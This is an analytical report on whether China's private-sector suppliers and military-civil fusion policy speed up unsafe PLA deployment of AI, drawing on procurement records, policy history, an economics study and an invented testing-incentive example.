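# Does China's private-sector model of AI development speed up unsafe military deployment? The evidence on military-civil fusion and commercial incentives

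## The claim and the terms needed to test it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy some of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies that also sell to civilians. The state encourages this through military-civil fusion, a policy to join the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. Critics worry that firms competing for profit may deliver systems they have not tested enough, and that the military may deploy them too early.

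In February 2026 a PLA procurement office banned Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private firm with 266 employees, from all military contracts for a year for submitting falsified bidding papers. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) reports that the firm had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for building military tools on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

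The offence concerned paperwork, so it doesn't show whether the firm's software worked, whether anyone had tested it or what the military used it for. Sun argues that the agility that helps a small firm win a contract ahead of state-owned giants also tempts it to overstate what it can do. That is plausible, but it only concerns bids, and the critics also worry about harm in the field.

### Private firms, reliability and safety

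In this report, a private firm is a company that reports no state ownership. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) use the same definition in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a Georgetown University study of PLA contracts, and call such companies "nontraditional vendors". They relied on company websites and business registers, and they warn that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state.

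Some writers doubt that "private firm" is a meaningful category in China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI as a risk to American security, says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". But even a firm under heavy Party influence can go bankrupt, and the critics worry about how the need for sales affects a firm's products. Hidden ownership is a more practical problem. If some firms recorded as private are actually state firms, any real difference between private and state firms will look smaller than it is.

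Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions of use. NIST, the American standards institute, cites an international standard that ties the term to a given period and given conditions. Guidance software that had worked well in the Ariane 4 rocket failed when European engineers reused it in the faster Ariane 5, which destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996. Software that moves from a civilian customer to a military one also faces new conditions.

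A system is safe in a particular use if it is unlikely to cause death, injury or destruction that nobody intended. For armed forces, the possible harms go beyond crashes and misfires. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Stokes (2024) includes the case in which one state's autonomous system does something that the other state interprets as an escalation.

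A tool's reliability doesn't determine whether its use is safe. A translation tool that garbles one sentence in ten is unreliable, but an officer can use it to skim foreign newspapers with little risk if he asks a linguist about anything important. A missile that always hits the coordinates it receives is reliable, but using it is unsafe if those coordinates come from image-recognition software that nobody has tested over a city. If the software misidentifies a building, the missile will hit the wrong target.

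Unsafe deployment means putting a system to military use before testing has shown it fit for that use, when its failure could do serious harm. Such a system can include both a missile and the software that supplies its data. The definition excludes a faulty stock-control program for boots because its failure would not do serious harm.

No amount of testing proves that software has no faults, so "fit" can only mean that the buyer has good evidence that the system works for its intended use. For autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires verification (checking that the system meets its specification), validation (checking that it does the job) and realistic trials, both during development and under operational conditions. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it generally doesn't apply to decision support systems, meaning software that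 sorts information or proposes options for a commander who then decides, even when the decision is whom to strike.

### From request to combat

"Deployment" covers several stages, and news reports often run them together. There are five:

1. Request. A military unit publishes a request for proposals, a notice of what it wants to buy.
2. Contract. An award notice names the winning supplier, often with the price.
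3. Trial. Troops or researchers try the system out.
4. Regular service. Units use it as part of their ordinary work.
5. Use in combat.

Evidence that a system has reached one stage does not show that it has reached the next. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them, so this is evidence only of a request. There is evidence of later stages for DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes contracts and says that pilots of some systems have begun. Stokes also mentions an April 2023 news report of a PLA trial of AI for aiming artillery.

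Public evidence becomes scarce at the fourth stage. Elsa Kania judged in *“AI weapons” in China’s military innovation* (Brookings, 2020) that nobody could say with high confidence whether the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. Stokes found that public information on fielded systems was still sparse in 2024, and in October 2025 Reuters described the extent of deployment as a state secret. China has not fought a major war since 1979. Asia Times cites an account of the American military going further, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to target bombing sites in Iran.

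Some announcements fit none of the stages. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour on combat-support tasks. The unveiling showed that the product existed, but not that a unit had bought it, let alone come to depend on it.

### The claim as a chain

Stated in full, the claim that China's private-sector model speeds up unsafe military deployment has five links:

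1. Private firms supply a material share of Chinese military AI.
2. The profit motive makes them offer less-tested products.
3. The military fails to catch this.
4. The military uses the products where failure does serious harm.
5. All this happens sooner, or is worse, than it would be with state suppliers or in other countries.

The claim is true only if every link holds. Someone who gave each link a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about a one-in-three chance. If a link fails, the PLA's use of AI could still be unsafe, but the danger would have a different source, and a remedy aimed at private suppliers would not address it.

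The first link has the most public evidence. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues examined were private by their definition, and private companies won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that the Jamestown Foundation studied. But the number of firms is a poor measure of the value or importance of what they sell. A single product can also combine state and private work. Norinco's vehicle, for example, came from a state firm but ran on a private company's open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement.

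The second and third links are separate, though critics often treat them as one. Sellers in every trade exaggerate, which is partly why buyers run trials. A hasty supplier does damage only if the buyer skips testing and evaluation, tests badly, or sees poor results and goes ahead anyway. In the 100 Trust case, the buyer did eventually catch the false documents.

The fourth link depends on what the software is for. Stokes expected the PLA to adopt AI early in maintenance and logistics, where a mistake mostly costs money. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a second Georgetown study, reviewed thousands of public requests from 2023 and 2024. It identified none for a major weapons system but did find some for software to support targeting. So if the privately supplied products in these notices do serious harm, they may well do it through the advice that commanders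 receive.

### Why the fifth link needs a comparison

If the first four links all hold, the PLA would be using poorly tested private products in dangerous places, but it would still be unclear whether private ownership contributed. The claim that the private-sector model speeds up unsafe deployment implies that the PLA would deploy AI more slowly or more carefully without it. Nobody can observe China without its private AI firms, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

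Any test of the claim must rule out explanations for unsafe deployment other than commercial incentives. Kania warned in a 2020 paper for Brookings that the PLA might rush out weapons that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable" in pursuit of a technological advantage over rivals, but state-owned suppliers would face that pressure too. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) blames Beijing's desire to hasten progress. Its cautionary example is the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which happened at a reactor the Soviet state designed, built and ran without a private supplier.

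The United States also gets military AI from private firms. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for operational use, according to Xinhua's *Pentagon announces deals with AI companies for classified networks* (2026). Asia Times goes further and says the two countries are converging, since both now depend on private firms for military power. If so, a fault found equally in both countries is not evidence against China's model in particular.

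A fair test therefore needs cases that differ in as few respects as possible. Chinese robot dogs from private firms and Chinese armed drones from state firms have the same military customer but different owners. American defence start-ups seek profit, as China's private firms do, but answer to a different government. Chinese carmakers also face commercial pressure at home, but they sell to civilians, and crashes on public roads are harder to hide. Anthropic refused to let its military customer use its models for some purposes, which raises the question of whether a Chinese firm could do the same.

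All of these comparisons are imperfect. State-owned firms remain sheltered from competition in major weapons systems, as McFaul and colleagues point out, so private firms are left mostly with software and smaller equipment. If state firms' products proved more harmful, the reason might be that those firms make deadlier types of equipment, such as missiles. Faster deployment and less safe deployment are also separate findings, because a private firm could halve the delivery time of a well-tested system without making it unsafe.

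### What outsiders can and cannot see

The PLA's purchasing notices are the richest public source of evidence. The PLA publishes them to attract bids, especially from companies it has not worked with before, and some are surprisingly specific. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices, many with delivery deadlines of three to six months. They read the short deadlines and small budgets as signs of experimentation and prototyping. A three-month deadline would be alarming for a targeting system bound for front-line units but ordinary for a laboratory prototype, and it is often unclear from a notice which the buyer wants. The researchers could not establish whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced, or how the systems performed in tests. The notices have since disappeared from the internet, and the study gives no references to individual documents, so other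 researchers cannot easily check its interpretation.

Award notices add the winner and, in about three-quarters of the cases that McFaul and colleagues gathered, the price. They leave out classified contracts, which probably skews the public record in two directions. The PLA uses open bidding partly to reach newcomers, so the record may overstate the private share of all contracts. But a firm that does well in public bidding can also move on to invitation-only contracts, which do not appear in the record.

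Patents and research papers show what engineers are attempting. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and cautioned that a patent does not necessarily mean the technology works. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a later Reuters review, drew on more than 80 papers and patents to show that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of American models. This is good evidence of the researchers' methods but poor evidence that the military uses the systems. Performance figures in such papers also need care. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the figure, which measures the speed of the assessments and not their quality.

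Chinese military journals are surprisingly frank. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, an earlier CSET study, draws on 59 articles to set out the obstacles that Chinese defence experts describe. State media publish pictures of exercises and new equipment, but the people who choose them have an interest in how the PLA looks. Satellites help with studying ships and aircraft, but much less with software, as Stokes notes.

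Classified contracts, military test results and accident reports are mostly not public. Penalties for suppliers are only partly public, because the first tier of the three-tier system SecurityWeek describes is a private warning list. Sun reports that Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registers, court records and academic databases, and fears that it will restrict access to procurement notices next.

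The lack of accident reports is good evidence of safety only if accidents would probably have come to light. If unsafe AI systems in PLA service caused one serious accident every two years, and one accident in twenty became known abroad, outsiders would hear of no accidents in 97.5 per cent of years, compared with 100 per cent if the systems were perfectly safe. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, a year without reports is only slightly more likely with safe systems than with unsafe ones. There would also be no reports if the PLA had put few such systems into regular service.

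Secrecy is not evidence of hidden disasters either, because a military that conceals its failures conceals many of its successes too. It also complicates comparisons between countries, since a simple count of reported accidents would tend to make the more open country look more dangerous.

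## Military-civil fusion: what it asks of companies and what it offers them

Through military-civil fusion, the Chinese state tries to bring civilian companies into the military market. The policy could hasten unsafe deployment by making it easier for firms to start selling to the PLA, or by letting them sell with less proof that their products work. There is plenty of public evidence of easier entry but no clear public evidence of a lower standard of proof, though the PLA publishes few of its rules in full.

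### From arms factories to start-ups

The policy's forerunner, civil-military integration, moved work in the opposite direction. Deng Xiaoping introduced it in 1978 to encourage state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, so a weapons factory might also make motorcycles. McFaul and colleagues say the aim was to boost the civilian economy and make the defence industry more efficient. At the time, China had hardly any private firms for the military to buy from.

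President Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and policymakers under him studied how other countries, including the United States, did it. Progress was slow. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Kania (2023) blames weak coordination at the top, a defence industry that stayed largely closed to newcomers, and too little sharing of resources.

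Xi Jinping expanded the policy after he came to power in 2012. In 2016 the Party leadership, the government and the Central Military Commission jointly issued guidelines for developing the economy and national defence together. Reformers broke up the General Armaments Department, a corruption-prone body that had run weapons research and buying, and moved much of its work to a new Equipment Development Department. In 2017 Xi became director of a new central commission for fusion, and the Party wrote the policy into its constitution. His version covers data, capital and staff as well as technology, and extends to emergency response and wartime mobilisation.

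Military-civil fusion still has no dedicated law. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, report that a draft has circulated since 2018 but remains unpublished. Companies therefore deal with many guidelines, funds and local schemes, and basic matters such as intellectual property protection remain unsettled.

Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear and the goals have stayed the same. One possible reason is that the United States has sanctioned or blacklisted many organisations linked to fusion since 2020, so a company that advertises the connection attracts scrutiny from American officials. This is a guess, though it fits the timing.

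The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in March 2026, shows the change of vocabulary, but the substance of the policy remains. In EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, the relevant chapter is about "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" and does not use "fusion" as a name for the policy. The government undertakes to "improve the channel for military adoption" of advanced civilian technology, improve the management of equipment buying, and make military and civilian standards more compatible.

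Compatible standards could improve or reduce safety. If the PLA accepts a civilian certificate in place of its own trial, a product could reach troops without being tested under military conditions. But if civilian manufacturers adopt the stricter military standard, their products may become more robust before the PLA buys them. The plan doesn't determine which will happen.

### What the policy changes for a supplier

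A company that wants to develop or make military equipment often needs a licence, and small firms have found the process expensive. A Beijing law firm quoted by Kania complained of high barriers to entry, overlapping authorities, long application times and high upkeep costs. The state has since cut the number of certificates from four to three. Grevatt reports in *China launches ‘deregulation trial’ for private sector defence contractors* that the Equipment Development Department also began trialling simpler registration during the 2021–25 plan for firms that work mainly in civilian technology.

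These changes reduce paperwork and waiting time, which matter most to small firms. They don't by themselves exempt companies from testing, because licensing is a check on the company, and the buyer still has to accept the product. But a lighter review may let in some badly run companies, leaving more problems to be found in later trials.

Once a firm has its licence, it has to find out what the military wants. In 2015 the PLA opened a website listing its equipment needs. The site makes finding a customer cheaper and quicker, and probably lowers prices by attracting more bidders. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine that favours the policy, says the state applies the same quality standards and acceptance checks to private and state-owned suppliers. If so, the wider competition does not lower the standards a winning bidder must meet.

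Liao and Arostegui, of the US Army War College, are more critical of how the state enforces its standards. Heads of the state arms conglomerates hold the rank of vice-minister and have considerable influence over the officials who buy from them, so the conglomerates' contracts often have vague specifications, weak performance targets and flexible deadlines. Private firms without that influence may well have to meet stricter terms, which would count against the idea that private suppliers are treated more leniently.

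The PLA also has faster routes to commercial technology. In 2017 it set up a rapid-response unit in Shenzhen, which Kania thinks was probably inspired by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The Chinese unit's projects, which have included drone swarms, typically have short delivery times. The army also began an annual contest for unmanned ground vehicles in 2016, and the Rocket Force has sponsored one for software that recognises objects in images. Contests let the buyer compare products on the same task before committing any money, but a vehicle that wins on a prepared course may still fail in mud or under jamming.

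Subsidies and tax relief lower the cost of developing a product. By 2022 the government had set up more than 30 industrial demonstration bases with tax incentives, subsidies and infrastructure for civilian firms entering defence. In zones such as those in Chengdu and Xi'an, local governments also provide research space and shared equipment, which could make testing cheaper. However, if a subsidy depends on a firm's status as a military supplier, the firm receives it whether or not its products work. Kania observes that once Beijing declares fusion a priority, organisations relabel less relevant work as fusion.

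State investment funds put larger sums into companies. Central and local governments launched funds worth tens of billions of yuan between about 2016 and 2020, and one reportedly raised 30.2 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) in its first round. Kania warns that the amounts announced are not necessarily the amounts invested. Sichuan Tengden, a private drone maker founded in 2016 by a former state aircraft designer, received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. A firm can receive such money before it has sold anything and use it to pay for prototypes and trials that early sales would not cover. The investment also gives the local government a financial interest in whether the firm wins contracts.

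Joint laboratories bring company and military engineers together before there is a product to sell. In 2016 a PLA naval university set one up for undersea optical networks with two cable makers and a civilian university in Beijing. The companies share the cost of research and learn early what the navy needs, which can save them months of work on the wrong design. Collaboration may also reveal some faults sooner. But engineers who have developed a system together are not ideal judges of whether it is ready, so joint development does not replace an independent trial.

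None of these measures openly reduces the duty to test, which the PLA regulates separately. Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines* covers those regulations. The military representatives who oversee contracts and production at the PLA's suppliers are a greater concern. Liao and Arostegui describe chronic shortages of staff and technical expertise among them. By 2022, roughly 80 per cent of the representatives were civilians on military contracts, many of them recruited directly from the private sector and unfamiliar with military procedures.

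Liao and Arostegui think the weakness in the PLA's staffing is greatest at private firms, because those firms have less influence than state-owned ones and understand military rules less well. This is some of the best evidence that the PLA might check private suppliers less well than state-owned ones. Because the weakness is on the PLA's side, it would be a problem even if every private supplier were scrupulous.

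### New rules since 2025

China's revised regulations on military equipment research came into force on 1 March 2025. Their 49 articles cover quality control, costs, acceptance procedures and confidentiality, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025). The official aims include high quality, efficiency and low costs. Those aims can conflict when a test goes badly near a deadline, and the public summary includes no rule for that case. Army Technology, a trade publication, noted that the defence ministry gave few details beyond the list of topics.

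Rules on awards for military research followed on 1 July 2025. They make combat effectiveness the only benchmark, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on awarding military scientific research* (2025). That should discourage researchers from chasing prizes with work that has no military use. Whether it also encourages careful testing depends on how the judges measure effectiveness, because an impressive demonstration is much easier to see than a low failure rate over two years of service.

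In December 2025 the Equipment Development Department issued norms of professional conduct. QOSHE's *The Chinese Military's Rotten Core* (2026), a commentary, treats them as an admission of entrenched corruption in buying and maintaining weapons. In October 2025, Beijing had purged nine senior military leaders, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The new five-year plan includes promises to refine the procurement system and supervise major projects more closely. It also includes a promise to "fast-track" unmanned and intelligent combat forces, so the officers responsible for closer supervision will also be under pressure to move quickly.

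As written, the recent changes mostly tighten control over suppliers and buyers. Liao and Arostegui doubt that more rules will help much, because China lacks outside checks strong enough to enforce its existing rules. Almost no information about how suppliers carry out their contracts becomes public.

Private firms that want to sell to the Chinese military may gain nothing from a proposed revision of the civilian Government Procurement Law. The draft, which China's legislature opened for public consultation in June 2026, guarantees all businesses "equal participation", according to Trivium China's *Legislature seeks input on Government Procurement Law* (2026). But the PLA buys equipment under its own regulations, which took effect in November 2021. *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations*, by Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez, describes them as largely undisclosed.

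### Has the policy brought private firms in?

Some analysts see a system that uses the whole economy. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* describes a ten-year project to combine national planning, security strategy and control of technology under Xi's direct authority. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee 2023), a study of Chinese defence AI for a German research group, also finds that China is using its dynamic civilian economy to advance military AI, though Lee thinks the PLA is still far from any revolutionary use of it.

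Some figures support this view. Xinmin Weekly cites a count by the brokerage AVIC Securities in which the number of listed companies of civilian origin that supply the military rose from 25 in 2014 to 143 in 2024, though such companies are not necessarily private. The magazine says private firms used to make only ordinary components but now build whole subsystems, and that a few have led entire projects.

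Sceptics note that few private firms take part. According to Kania, Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech companies worked on defence projects in 2019, mostly in supporting roles. Liao and Arostegui say ten state-owned conglomerates still dominate the defence industry and use their political backing and privileged access to state finance to crowd out competitors. They also mention complex licensing, strict secrecy rules and weak protection of intellectual property. Without stronger protection, a company might reasonably hesitate to show a valuable algorithm to a state-owned rival.

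Some apparent newcomers are also not new. China Far East International Tendering presented itself as a civilian contractor, but it was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, one of the ten conglomerates. Its ownership drew attention in 2024, when it was implicated in a major leak of classified information while handling purchases for a PLA unit.

The evidence on favouritism is mixed. Among the repeat winners of AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues examined, private firms won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they were recorded as bidders, and state-owned firms won 63 per cent. These rates are consistent with fair competition, but the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, and the comparison leaves out firms that won fewer than two contracts. State-owned firms also won the most valuable contracts, so the similar rates may come from a part of the market that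 matters little to the conglomerates.

Slow payment would hurt small firms most because they have less cash in reserve, but there is little public evidence that payment is slow. China Galaxy Securities' *整体业绩符合预期，“十五五”多领域掘金* (2025), a broker's report, found that unpaid customer bills and inventories both rose at listed defence companies in the first nine months of 2025. Revenue grew by 5.1 per cent while net profit fell by 11.8 per cent, which the analysts attribute mainly to price cuts and a rush to deliver before the five-year plan ended. The rush alone could explain the rise in unpaid bills, since customers normally owe more just after a large delivery. The figures also combine state-owned and private companies.

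Sanctions are a more obvious deterrent for a company with foreign customers or suppliers, but most of the private suppliers in the Georgetown study were not under American sanctions and faced only the risk of them. The most successful private firm in the study, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that Washington put on a trade blacklist in 2019. The blacklisting evidently did not deter iFlytek Digital from military work. It may even have made that work more attractive, since a company that has already lost access to American technology has less to lose.

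Both sides can be right about the facts they cite. Two per cent of a very large number of technology companies is enough to change the market for military software, even if the conglomerates keep control of aircraft, ships and missiles. The sceptics' best participation figures also date from 2019 or earlier, while the most detailed contract data are from 2023 and 2024.

McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the policy caused the growth that did occur. Of the private suppliers they studied, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, just as the PLA opened its website and Xi expanded the policy. But China's civilian technology industry was growing quickly in those years, and many of these companies might have appeared and sought government customers anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar firms that had different access to the policy's benefits.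 Nobody has published such a comparison for military suppliers, but three economists have made a similar one for the police.

### What police contracts did for facial-recognition firms

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether access to government data helps a company develop products for other customers. Facial-recognition software learns from large numbers of images, and Chinese police forces have vast amounts of street video. A company that works for the police can train its software on that video and may then use what it has learned in commercial products, such as a system for tracking shoppers.

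The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the companies' names. They measured each company's output from the official register of new software and major upgrades. A machine-learning model sorted the products by intended customer. Its median accuracy in tests was 72 per cent, so the counts of commercial products contain a fair amount of error.

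The economists compared two groups of companies that had won police contracts: 387 whose first contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person, and 532 whose first came from an area with few. The first group probably received much more video. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because better companies win more contracts. Their method, called triple differences, measures how each group's output changed after the contract and subtracts one change from the other. It also allows for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide trends.

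Three years after the contract, companies in the group with less data had each released an estimated 5.8 more commercial products, and those in the group with more data had each released 7.7 more. The estimated effect of the additional data is therefore 1.9 products, about 20 per cent of average output before the contract. The standard error is 0.55, so the plausible range is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The additional data also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, so the companies did not neglect one market for the other.

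The companies with more data could have had other advantages, such as better political connections or richer local customers. But the two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the result held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they looked only at companies working outside their home provinces. This is good evidence that government contracts can strengthen a company's civilian business. The study counted products but did not test them, so it provides no evidence about their reliability.

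Police contracts are an imperfect guide to military ones. Police video of faces resembles what a shop's cameras record, but a recording of a submarine has no obvious retail use. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that legal or technical limits can stop companies from reusing government data, although companies still benefit if they can reuse the software trained on it. A military customer has good reason to forbid reuse of both the data and the software to protect its secrets. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) adds that the commercial gains from such contracts were mostly in surveillance technology. The study also measured what civilian business gained from government work, while the PLA mainly wants technology to flow from civilian companies to the military.

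More companies bid for the contracts that came with more video, and they offered lower prices, so they seem to have understood the data's value. A first contract with the PLA may bring less data, but it can lead to invitation-only work, which McFaul and colleagues note may have higher margins than civilian sales. A small company could rationally accept a first military contract at little or no profit, but it would then have less money to test what it delivers.

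## How profit can lower reliability, and how it can raise it

A supplier that cuts its testing saves money and can deliver sooner. It keeps the savings if the buyer never notices, but may lose far more than it saved if the buyer finds out and goes elsewhere. The profit motive can therefore lower or raise reliability, depending on what the buyer knows, how it chooses a supplier and what happens after a failure.

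### Why a supplier may test too little

Suppliers usually know more about the defects in their products than buyers do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that customers cannot directly judge the safety of aviation software, and they expect the same difficulty with machine-learning models, whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain. Customers who can't tell which firm has been careful have no reason to pay more for its product, so the careful firm pays for its tests and earns nothing extra. A firm can also be wrong about its own product, and overconfident engineers will test too little even when they mean well.

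It doesn't help if the buyer uses the seller's definition of safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this is happening in the United States, and that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, which makes it easier for the military to adopt their models.

The advantage of being first gives firms another reason to test less. If the contract tends to go to whoever delivers first, every month of testing lowers a firm's chance of winning. The first firm to market may also lock in its users and get scarce data and staff before its rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on civilian AI developers, who risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release to test more. But Askell and colleagues concede that being first is sometimes no advantage, because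 a later entrant can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. In military procurement, the value of being first depends largely on the buyer, which sets the deadline and decides how much weight to give early delivery.

Much of the harm from a faulty product falls on people who neither made it nor bought it. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered owners, other drivers and pedestrians. The people at risk from a faulty weapon are soldiers and nearby civilians, none of whom chose the supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from decision support software can be very hard to trace, since a commander who acts on bad advice may never learn that the software was at fault.

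### Why reliability may pay

A firm that expects to deal with the same customer for decades has a reason to keep that customer satisfied, especially in defence, where a supplier of specialised equipment may have only one possible buyer at home. A small Chinese firm hoping to move on to invitation-only work could lose much more than one sale after a failure.

However, the prospect of repeat business gives a supplier a reason to make its products reliable only if it could lose that business. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in American military accidents, reports that the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but kept Northrop Grumman, which had built the system,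 to work on the redesign.

Liability and reputation can make firms pay for the harm they cause. Drug companies, like AI firms, gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make dangerous drugs expensive for their makers. AI firms may feel less of this pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that many of them see falling behind competitors as a greater threat to their survival than a rare, very large legal claim. A firm also cannot pay out more than it owns, so a small software company has no more reason to fear a claim for a lost warship than any other claim that would bankrupt it.

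Troops have the most direct interest in reliable equipment, and they sometimes refuse to use what doesn't work. Operators of the same type of steering system as the McCain's told Navy investigators that they regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. If enough units don't use a product, its maker will struggle to sell the next version.

But soldiers can't always refuse unreliable equipment. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for the US Army, recalled an early control panel for the Patriot air defence system that was so sensitive an insect could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it, and soldiers had to use it.

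Soldiers can also misjudge which equipment is reliable. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, cites a survey in which soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also describes the opposite error, automation bias, or trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In a Texas National Security Review interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he says people soon learn to distrust an algorithm that is right half the time, but find it much harder to challenge one that is right nine times in ten. Soldiers' refusal to use unreliable tools therefore probably removes those that fail often, but not those whose failures are rare and severe.

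### An invented example: two firms and one contract

In this invented example, two firms compete for a military contract that would earn the winner 10 million yuan in profit before testing costs. Each firm chooses to test its product for either two months or eight. Testing costs 0.25 million yuan a month whether the firm wins or loses, so two months cost 0.5 million and eight months cost 2 million.

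If both firms test for the same time, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one tests for less time, it is faster and wins 80 per cent of the time. The product has a 30 per cent chance of failing in use after short testing and a 5 per cent chance after long testing. If the winner's product fails, it pays a penalty of P million yuan, which could be a fine, lost future sales or both.

A firm's expected profit is its chance of winning, multiplied by the contract profit minus the expected penalty, less the cost of testing. In millions of yuan:

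| | Rival tests for 2 months | Rival tests for 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests for 2 months | 0.5 × (10 − 0.3P) − 0.5 = 4.5 − 0.15P | 0.8 × (10 − 0.3P) − 0.5 = 7.5 − 0.24P |
| Firm tests for 8 months | 0.2 × (10 − 0.05P) − 2 = −0.01P | 0.5 × (10 − 0.05P) − 2 = 3 − 0.025P |

When there is no penalty (P = 0), a firm earns more by testing briefly, whatever its rival does. The firm earns 4.5 million instead of nothing if the rival also tests briefly, and 7.5 million instead of 3 million if the rival tests for longer. Both firms therefore test for two months, and the military gets a product with a 30 per cent chance of failure.

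Suppose instead that both firms are testing for eight months. Neither gains by switching to two months if 3 − 0.025P is at least 7.5 − 0.24P. That requires 0.215P to be at least 4.5, so P must be at least about 21 million. Eight months is also the better reply to a rival that tests for only two months if −0.01P is at least 4.5 − 0.15P, which requires a penalty of at least about 32 million. Taking back the whole 10 million profit would therefore be too small a penalty to change either firm's choice.

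If the penalty is between 12 and 21 million, both firms would earn more if both tested for eight months than if both tested for two, but each can earn even more by cutting its own testing. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Between 21 and 32 million, either both firms testing for eight months or both testing for two can persist, so a firm's choice depends on how long it expects its rival to test. Even above 32 million, a firm that tests for eight months makes a small expected loss if its rival tests for two, and it might prefer not to bid.

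If the military traces only a quarter of failures to the supplier, the expected penalty falls to a quarter, so the thresholds rise fourfold, to about 84 million and 129 million. Few small firms could pay that much. Tracing every failure would have the same effect as quadrupling the penalty, without requiring the firm to have more money.

The buyer could also catch hasty work before paying for it. If it rejected 56 per cent of products that had undergone only short testing, and none that had undergone long testing, long testing by both firms would be stable without a penalty. This is because a firm that switched to short testing would expect 0.8 × 0.44 × 10 − 0.5, or about 3 million, which is what it earns with long testing.

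Changing the terms of the competition would also lower the penalty needed. If the buyer didn't favor the faster firm, a penalty of 12 million would be enough to make long testing the better choice against any rival. If the buyer still favored the faster firm but paid for both firms' tests, the thresholds would fall to about 14 million and 21 million.

### Would a state-owned supplier choose differently?

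The arithmetic is the same whoever owns the firms. A manager at a state-owned company who cares more about promotion than profit faces the same choice if promotion goes to whoever delivers first. The penalty for a failed product is then damage to the manager's career, which may be small if the manager has changed posts before the fault appears. The buyer's ability to detect failure therefore matters more in this example than ownership does.

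The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, illustrates this pressure inside a government programme. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, reports that managers under schedule pressure ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Private companies built the aircraft, but the pressure to cut the tests came from the government's schedule and funding.

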